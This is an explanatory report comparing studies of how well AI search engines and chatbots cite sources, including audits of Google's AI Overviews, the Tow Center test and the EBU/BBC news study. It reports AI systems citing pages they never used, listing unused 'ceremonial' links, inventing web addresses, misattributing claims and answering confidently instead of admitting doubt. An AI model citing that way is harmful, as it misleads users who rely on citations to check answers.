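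Researchers validate an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and the results vary. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 93% agreement on a random sample. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks, which they call moderate. Human raters are an imperfect standard too, since the two in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

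That audit also reports the two kinds of error separately, which is more informative than overall agreement. Measured against one of the raters, Google's Gemini 3 Flash missed none of 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one. The judges wrongly flagged three to five of 55 supported claims, or 5% to 9%. These false flags matter a great deal when the engine is good. If 5% of an engine's claims lack support and the judge also flags 7% of the supported ones, the measured rate of unsupported claims will be about 12%, more than double the true rate.

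Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, guard against this by letting the model judge only approve citations, not reject them. It must also quote the passage that supports its verdict. A person decides every case in which judgement might count against the engine.

### What later audits found

Stanford researchers developed SourceCheckup to check medical answers automatically. Its preprint, as described by Stanford HAI, tests how well language models cite medical references and whether those references support the claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper on health misinformation, reports that SourceCheckup showed that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model retrieved its sources. Requiring support for every claim in an answer is a demanding standard. If each of ten claims independently has a 95% chance of being supported,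 the whole answer will be fully supported only about 60% of the time.

DeepTRACE is more useful for comparing engines because it includes you.com. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine systems 303 questions, 168 on debates such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels and 135 from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 2025. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations the engine gave divided by the number it could have given from its own list of sources. A statement counts as unsupported only if no page on that list supports it, including pages the engine didn't cite for that statement.

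Between 40% and 68% of citations were accurate in the ordinary search products of you.com, Microsoft and Perplexity. The audit also covered "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report.

| System (August 2025) | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
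| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

You.com does well in the first two columns and badly in the third, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 53 statements and 42 citations, about 30 of them accurate. Only 24 of the statements were relevant to the question, and if three-quarters of those had no support, just six were supported. Most of the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the audit had set aside as irrelevant, a label meant mainly for introductions and closing remarks, or be concentrated on those six.

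One possible cause is that DeepTRACE compares each statement with one page at a time. A statement that needs two pages, like the one about the granite and the paint, therefore counts as unsupported, and research reports often combine pages. The paper may also contain mistakes. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text, and it lists exactly 87.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode on three different measures. The audit is decent evidence that citation errors were common in 2025, but its figures for unsupported statements are too doubtful to use for ranking you.com against its competitors.

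In 2026, Amani and colleagues studied real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that more than 600 people had donated. They also sent 1,000 of the prompts to models from the same companies. The citation attached to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the system had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, claims without support scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation.

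When a claim lacks a supporting citation, the evidence was often in the search results and the engine failed to cite it, so the claim was not invented. These missing citations are less of a problem for accuracy than for users who want to check an answer. The differences between the four companies are less certain. To protect the donors' privacy, Amani and colleagues had a model from each company judge that company's conversations, so a lenient model could make its own company look better.

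Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 questions using the same research program, so that the results would reflect the model rather than the rest of a commercial product. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. The paper calls this measure "factual accuracy", though it tests whether the cited page supports the claim. Newer models did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Claude Opus 4.5.

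When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many. This is plausible, but longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more difficult claims.

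*Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses five levels to grade how closely an answer follows its source, so a claim can be rated partly right. It finds that 30.6% of citations distort the page they point to. Onweller and colleagues use yes-or-no verdicts instead, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether citations improved or got worse.

### Support is not faithfulness

A citation can pass all of these tests even if the model didn't use the page to write the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page caused the model to write it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from its training data and then look for a matching page. If it finds one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation looks identical to a faithful one. If it picks a page about Berlin's nightlife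 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalisation.

To see how common this is, the researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. It first writes an answer without citations, then a version with them. The researchers gave it questions from Google users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase alone is not evidence, so a model whose citations depended on meaning should ignore it.

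When Command R+ repeated the original phrase in its new answer, it still cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from the random group. The rate was 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

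They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites a passage without a planted phrase. The control matters most for passages that the model already cited for another statement. If any citation counts, the model cites these passages 79% to 90% of the time after planting. But it cited all of them before planting, because the researchers chose only passages it had cited. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted phrase, which would avoid the worst of this problem. Their 57% figure is safer still, since the model had not cited those passages before.

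Even so, Khan and Bhuyan found much lower rates for relevant but uncited passages: 14% on the same collection of Google questions, 9% and 15% on two others based on Wikipedia, and 3% on one drawn from the wider web. The two studies used different models, prompts and planted phrases, and Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the phrase did not reappear. Neither study gives a rate for a commercial engine. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the original.

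The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the model may have learned Ledger's role from the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that confirming this would require examining the model's internals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) does this by altering signals inside a model to find which parts influence its citations.

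Users who read the cited page need only for it to support the answer. Faithfulness matters more to users who trust the link without clicking, because they assume the answer depends on the page. If it does, correcting the page should change the answer, but a model answering from memory can repeat the old answer and still cite the page.

The record of which pages a model opened offers a partial check. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed since its training. In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it opened no pages and relied on the snippets in the search results. For example, they asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, though Enrique Lores had replaced him in March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

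Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is a failure of support. They gave Luna and six open model set-ups the same search results. Unfaithful citations appeared in 6.4% of answers based only on snippets, compared with 2.3% of answers where the model had opened a page and cited it. Weaker models may explain part of that gap, since the least accurate one also skipped the pages most often. But a more direct test also suggests that reading the page matters. Google's open model Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page in the search results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers gave it that page directly, it accepted none.

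## Why two 2026 audits of AI Overviews report different support rates

In 2026, two teams measured how well Google's AI Overviews match the pages they cite. Oumi, an AI start-up working for the New York Times, found that 33% of claims lacked support, while researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that 11.0% did. Both figures come from the months after Google moved its overviews to Gemini 3. Both teams split the overviews into claims and had a language model check each one, but their audits differed in almost everything else.

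### The Oumi analysis for the New York Times

Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

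*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a program that ran each search in an automated browser, took a screenshot of the overview and converted the picture to text. The program then followed the citations. Most of Google's citation links point to a text fragment, a passage that the browser highlights when the page opens, and the program collected only that passage. Oumi used GPT-5 to compare the overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the collected passages supported the overview.

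Oumi kept an overview only if every citation led to a passage that the program could find. That left 1,609 overviews from the February round, containing 4,876 claims, about three each. Of these overviews, 630 (39%) were correct and fully supported, which Oumi calls "trustworthy". Another 842 (52%) were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and the remaining 9% were wrong. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. The rate was about 68% in correct overviews and roughly half in incorrect ones.

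"Correct" here refers only to the requested fact. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that one overview gave baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. That overview would count as correct if the question was about his age.

The Times also published some of the wrong answers from AI Overviews. Asked whether the Classical Music Hall of Fame had inducted Yo-Yo Ma, Google cited the organisation's site, which lists him as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it gave 1987 instead of 1986 and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another. Better retrieval might have corrected the museum's date,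 but it could not have corrected the other two answers, because Google already had the right pages.

The reported rise in unsupported answers is based on far fewer questions than the total of 4,326 searches. Webb compares the two Gemini versions on only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations from both rounds. Correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. News reports appear to have given these figures as shares of correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. With 158 questions, the 19-point rise could be off by about 11 points in either direction by chance alone, so support probably got worse, but the size of the change is uncertain.

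Longer answers might also explain the change, since a single unsupported claim makes an overview fail. If 80% of claims have support and errors are independent, an overview with three claims passes 51% of the time and one with four passes 41%. Webb suggests that models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more, but he gives no claim count for the Gemini 2 overviews, so we can't tell from his figures whether the change comes from worse support or longer answers.

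### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's analysis had "serious holes". In the fuller statement given in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), Google objected that Oumi used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark that is full of errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

The alleged errors in the benchmark have little effect on the results. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected selection of the questions, but Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. OpenAI's own check of SimpleQA found few faulty questions, which also suggests a small effect. Errors in the answer key can't change the claim-level support rate, because HallOumi++ compares claims with the cited passages, not the key.

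Google's objection to the AI judge is stronger. Webb replies that everyone in the field, including Google, uses AI judges, and that Oumi checked a sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. But those overviews contain only about 75 claims, so the true error rates could be several percentage points higher.

In an earlier, less reassuring test of the judge, Oumi (2025) measured the first public version of HallOumi on Oumi's own benchmark and reported a balanced accuracy of 74.8%, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. That beat every rival in the comparison, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.3%. But if a judge gets 75% of each kind right and 16% of claims lack support, it will flag three-quarters of the unsupported claims (12% of all claims) and a quarter of the supported ones (21% of all claims),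 for a measured unsupported rate of 33%. Webb describes HallOumi++ as more accurate than the first version, but Oumi had not released it when he wrote, so outsiders could not check.

Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid", though he stressed the need for outside tests. The objection matters most for the widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search showed an overview, a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If only 13.7% of searches showed one, as in the Washington University sample, the figure would be about 7 million. That figure still depends on everyday searches being as hard as SimpleQA's deliberately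 difficult questions.

Google itself could answer the objection with figures from real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, pointed out to Ortiz that Google had disputed Oumi's results without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own.

### The Washington University study

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used people's real searches. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, a program collected the trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and ran them in a fresh browser in Virginia. Just over half were about sport. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, which cited a median of eight pages each.

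The program saved each overview, the highlighted passages and the full text of the cited pages. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited. A claim therefore passed if any of those pages supported it, even if the link beside it led to a different page. Webb's description of Oumi's test suggests that it used the same rule, so neither audit measures citation precision.

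Xu and colleagues dropped 92 overviews that had no claims or cited only social media, which left 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview. Grok gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gives that time for 2025) |
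| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page says 2023) |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page says it loops around without entering orbit) |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

Claims with the last three labels count as unsupported, and they make up 11.0% of the total. Most of these claims go beyond the cited pages without contradicting them. The rate would be about 15% if the vague claims also counted as unsupported, and a strict judge might well reject the example about the Oscars.

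Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked both steps by hand. Grok had extracted 1,379 claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but it had missed 273 facts, so about a sixth of the facts in the overviews never received a verdict. The students then re-labelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98 of them. Grok had not wrongly flagged any supported claims in that sample.

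Grok rated the claim too favorably in both of its mistakes, but the sample is too small to show how often that happens. It included only 40 claims that Grok had passed, and such claims make up 89% of the total. If 5% of all the passed claims were unsupported, the overall unsupported rate would be about 15% instead of 11%. The two mistakes may have been milder, such as rating a vague claim as clear, which would not change the rate.

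The 11.0% is also too high because the program didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of the links. A claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if every incorrect or omitted claim in an overview that cited such a site had support there. That assumption is extreme, since these overviews usually cited other pages too, and support in a video doesn't remove a contradiction on another page.

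Some pages had also changed before the program read them. Only 48.2% of claims had support in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, but the program sometimes read the weather page hours or days later. Fewer than 2% of the overviews were in this category, so it can't have raised the overall rate of unsupported claims by more than about a percentage point.

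### How a third and a ninth can both be right

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Washington University, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA questions | Trending searches |
| Overviews checked for support | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per overview | About 3 | About 13 |
| Evidence | Highlighted passages | Full pages, except social media |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |

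The first difference between the audits is how much of a cited page they count as evidence. An overview might say, for example, that the lighthouse at Marrow Head first shone in 1871 and has a tower 31 metres tall. The link highlights a sentence with the date, but the height appears three paragraphs later on the same page. Oumi's method counts the height as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues' method counts it as supported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may draw on parts of the page outside the highlighted passage, or on pages it doesn't list.

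Oumi's test suits a reader who looks only at the highlighted passage. But the full page is better evidence of whether the cited page supports the claim, and Oumi's 33% is probably too high as a measure of that.

Research on legal citations shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a test that looked up the citations in AI-written legal texts in a national registry of court decisions. With one snapshot of the registry, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be made up. With another snapshot, taken from the same source ten weeks later, the rate for the same texts was 0.1% to 1.1%, and the four AI systems ranked in a different order. Checking whether a citation exists is simpler than checking whether a page supports a claim, but both tests will report a failure when the evidence exists but is missing from the tester's copy.

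The two teams may also have defined a "claim" differently. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts, while HallOumi checks whole sentences, which can contain several facts. If 11% of single facts lack support and errors are independent, a sentence with two facts will contain an unsupported one 21% of the time, and a sentence with three facts 30% of the time. Larger units could account for most of the gap even if the teams agreed about every fact. The effect would be smaller in practice, because unsupported facts tend to occur together. The difference between 3 and 13 claims per overview does not show how much larger Oumi's units were, because answers to one-fact questions may be shorter.

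A stricter judge alone could produce a gap this large. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI-written answers about scientific papers to five automatic judges, and the measured rate of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 examples that people had labelled, the most lenient judge recognised 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest recognised only 25% and caught 97%. Oumi says it designed HallOumi to make no assumptions when it checks a statement, while Xu and colleagues' instructions let Grok pass claims that the pages support only in broad terms. HallOumi++ was therefore probably the stricter judge, but nobody has published a comparison of the two on the same claims.

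The audits also used different questions. A trending search about last night's game or the Oscars leads to many news reports that repeat the same facts, so an overview with eight sources has many chances to include one that supports a given claim. SimpleQA questions cover obscure details that may appear on only a few pages. Subject matter made a moderate difference in the Washington University sample, where support ranged from about 86% to 95% across 18 of the categories after Xu and colleagues removed some searches for live information. Support may well be lower for trivia questions, but it would have to be much lower to explain the whole gap between the audits.

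Finally, the audits handled missing evidence differently. Xu and colleagues kept overviews whose social media sources they couldn't read, which raised their rate. Oumi discarded any overview with a citation it couldn't match to a highlighted passage. This avoided penalising Google for unreadable pages, but it removed well over half of the SimpleQA questions from the February results, and the remaining overviews may have been better or worse supported than those removed. Correcting Xu and colleagues' rate for the unread social media sources would widen the gap between the audits, so the other differences would have to account for a larger gap.

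### From claims to whole answers

The two audits' results look much more alike when whole overviews are compared. In the Washington University study, 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim that Grok extracted. In Oumi's audit, 39% were both correct and fully supported. Some incorrect overviews may also have been fully supported, for example when a cited page was wrong, so the total share of fully supported overviews in Oumi's audit lies between 39% and 48%.

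The resemblance comes from the difference in length. If each claim is unsupported with probability *q* and errors are independent, an overview with *n* claims is fully supported with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

| Unsupported claims | 3 claims per overview | 13 claims per overview |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 70% fully supported | 22% fully supported |
| 33% | 30% fully supported | Under 1% fully supported |

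Oumi found a higher rate of unsupported claims, which would imply far fewer fully supported answers if the overviews in both audits were the same length. However, the overviews Oumi audited were short enough to offset the higher rate.

By the formula, 22% of the Washington University overviews would have full support, about half the share that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length. If half had 5 claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but about 32% would have full support, because short overviews are more likely to have every claim supported.

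Errors also cluster, because several claims in one overview can fail together when a weather page changes, the evidence is in a video the program can't read, or the engine retrieves a poor set of pages. If every overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, only one or two of the 7,491 overviews would have support for fewer than half their claims. Xu and colleagues found 205, including 64 with no supported claims. The 10,816 unsupported claims fell in 4,350 overviews, about 2.5 in each, so more overviews were free of errors than if the errors had been independent.

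The 41.9% figure is probably too high, because Grok missed about a sixth of the facts. If it missed the only unsupported fact in an overview, that overview would count as fully supported.

A person asked to judge a whole overview at once would probably be more lenient than either audit. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) re-examined four collections of AI-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. One unsupported sentence should have made a summary unfaithful, but the labels often followed the average quality of the sentences instead. The researchers hand-checked 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and 61 contained a real error. Both audits, one by Oumi and the other by Xu and colleagues, avoid this problem by judging each claim first and then counting the overviews in which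 no claim failed.

### What a rerun on shared data would settle

Xu and colleagues saved both the highlighted passages and the full pages, and they have published their code and data. A researcher could therefore have Grok judge the same claims twice, once with only the passages and once with the full pages. The difference between the two support rates would show how much the choice of evidence matters for trending searches. If Oumi made HallOumi++ available, running it on the same claims and pages would isolate the effect of the judge. Scoring whole sentences instead of single facts would isolate the effect of claim size.

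These comparisons would also need a larger set of human labels, including several hundred claims that the judges had passed. Otherwise, a rerun could show that one judge is stricter than another, but not which is more accurate.

The researcher would have to use the saved overviews, because new searches would produce different ones. When the same trending search brought up an overview on two different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of links was identical in 0.24%.

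Measuring the effect of the questions would require running SimpleQA questions and trending searches during the same weeks and checking both with the same judge and the same kind of evidence. The saved data can't replace that test, and they don't include the social media posts that the program never read or the weather pages as they stood when Google wrote its answer. Oumi could separately examine the reported decline from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 by counting the claims in its saved overviews from October and February and comparing support claim by claim.

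## The right source: original publishers, working links and reliable pages

A page can support a claim and still be the wrong page to cite. Support scores compare the claim with the page's text, so they don't measure whether the link works for the reader, whether it leads to the original publisher, or whether the page is reliable.

A working link can lead to an article that only subscribers can read. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes an answer in which Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia without linking to the page. The Wikipedia page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so most readers could not have finished checking the claim.

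A copy of an article usually supports the same claims as the original, so a reader can check a fact against either, unless the publisher has since corrected only the original. But a citation to the copy sends the reader to another site instead of the original publisher's. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia Journalism Review, gives an example in which ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for the chatbot, but the copy made the article available anyway.

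Trust is harder to judge because it depends on the claim as well as the publisher. The travel blog that gives 1934 for the lamp at Marrow Head is wrong. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The BBC is reputable and the article may have been right at the time, but it isn't evidence of a trial in 2025. Asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini gave two links to the Kremlin and one to a Russian embassy. Those pages are good evidence of what the Russian government says, but they leave out the constitutional changes that let him stay in office.

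A link can work, lead to the original publisher and support the claim word for word even when the page is unreliable. For example, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports researchers' warning that chatbots cite Russian propaganda from outlets under EU sanctions.

### The Tow Center test

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and selected an excerpt from every article by hand. They gave all 200 excerpts to each tool, 1,600 queries in total, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They checked by hand whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and address.

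The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with large differences between them.

| Tool | Result on 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% of answers wrong |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than the free version, but also more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT search | 134 articles wrongly identified; never declined to answer |
| Copilot | Declined more queries than it answered |
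| DeepSeek | 115 excerpts credited to the wrong source |
| Gemini | One fully correct answer; over half of responses had invented or broken links |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to a publisher's home page instead of the article |
| Grok 3 | 94% of answers wrong; 154 links led to error pages |

Grok 3's 94% includes answers that named the right article and publisher but counted as partially incorrect because the web address was wrong. Grok often invented an address for an article it had correctly identified, so the figure overstates how often it failed to recognise one. A wrong address is a nuisance for a reader who knows the headline, but a serious failure for one who wants proof that the article exists.

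Few of the tools expressed any doubt, and ChatGPT did so in only 15 of its 200 responses. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free versions but also had higher error rates, mainly because they gave definite answers when they could have declined.

Invented links appear to have become less common since then. In Onweller and colleagues' 2026 audit, nearly all the links from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked, although it did not test the companies' consumer products.

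#### Blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which has no legal force. The results did not match the researchers' expectation that tools would answer questions about publishers that let them in and decline the rest. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, although the articles were behind a paywall and the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawler.

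Columbia Journalism Review suggests that Perplexity may have ignored the magazine's instructions, though the company says it respects them. A tool can also get information about a blocked article from copies or from pages that quote it. The researchers could not determine which explanation was correct because they saw only the answers and the publishers' public settings.

Access did not guarantee a good answer either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which shares a crawler with the Bing search engine, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool whose crawler is publicly known. Ten publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini sometimes declined to answer questions about their excerpts if the subject looked political.

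Licensing deals, which often give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, did not guarantee accurate citations either. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, and the tools identified its articles among the most accurately. OpenAI's deal with the owner of the *San Francisco Chronicle* covered the newspaper, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no link to the article. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten excerpts from the *Texas Tribune*, a Perplexity partner. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to measure how much a deal helps on average.

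#### What matching an excerpt represents

Tracing a paragraph to its source resembles what a reader does after finding a quotation without one, and it matters to publishers, who want credit and visits when a chatbot uses their work. But most people ask a search engine a question, and a tool that can't trace a paragraph may still find a good page about tariffs or bird flu. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often AI search engines answer ordinary questions incorrectly or how often their citations fail.

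The comparison with ordinary search is also one-sided. The researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so Google's success rate was 100% by design. They wanted a task that is easy with existing tools, and the AI tools often failed at it. The test can't show how much better Google would do than the AI tools on excerpts chosen without that condition.

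Query rewriting may be one reason for the failures. It helps with vague questions but can discard the exact wording needed to find a particular article. The researchers also sent each excerpt to each tool only once, so chance may have affected some of the results.

### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU and BBC study is closer to ordinary use because its questions were about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Journalists from the broadcasters evaluated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any editorial slant the assistant added. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues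 or significant issues.

The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common significant issue, appearing in 31% of responses, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
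| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises both averages considerably. Without it, about 34% of responses would have had a significant issue and about 18% a significant sourcing issue. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of responses, so Gemini's facts were about as reliable as the others'.

The 31% sourcing figure combines several faults. Journalists marked a response down if the cited page did not support a claim, if the response had no sources, or if it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. The figure therefore partly measures whether sources support the claims, and is not the share of responses with a dead link or an unreliable page.

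Gemini's problems were mostly of the second and third kinds. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses. In 54%, it named a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify, which no other assistant did in more than 4% of responses. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini began its explanation with "according to CBC News", but none of the five links it listed went to CBC.

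The wording of the questions may have encouraged this, because each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without finding its pages. Few users add such an instruction, so Gemini's rate could be lower in everyday use. Later versions also linked more often in the February 2026 news test by Suzgun and colleagues.

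Copilot and ChatGPT also produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that on polarising topics, readers who saw an error page might think it had quietly removed an article. Perplexity tended to list pages it had not used, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle calls "ceremonial citations". One answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine links to the Flemish broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The rest included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

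Perplexity repeated claims from satirical pieces on broadcasters' sites without saying they were satire. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and the German broadcaster ARD found that assistants cited comments from its audience forums instead of its news articles. Several of these pages belong to trusted publishers, so a test that rates only the publisher would miss the problem.

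The journalists were experts on the stories and on their own broadcasters' coverage. Their employers also had an interest in the result, since the EBU is pressing regulators to act on AI companies' use of news. This interest justifies some caution about borderline ratings, but it can't easily explain why the same journalists found three to five times as many significant sourcing issues in Gemini as in the other assistants.

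#### Changes since the first BBC round

The BBC had published a smaller study of its own in February 2025, which found significant issues in 51% of responses from December 2024. The 45% from the international study is not comparable because it covers many more broadcasters and languages. Among the BBC's own responses, the share fell from 51% to 37%.

The two BBC rounds contained 362 and 237 responses, so the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. The improvement is probably real, although the methods also changed slightly. It is more impressive because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

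Sourcing improved for every assistant except Gemini. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity also ended between 10% and 15%. Gemini's rate stayed at about 47%, even though its accuracy and context improved more than any other assistant's. But Gemini did begin to provide links to the BBC. In the first round, 25 responses, mostly from Gemini, had no direct link, compared with one in the second.

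When the results came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which suggests no newer round was available by then. The study therefore describes products more than a year old.

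### Do AI Overviews cite more credible websites?

Xu and colleagues at Washington University found that Google's AI Overviews cite more credible websites than those in Google's search results. They report that Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo had found the reverse in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026).

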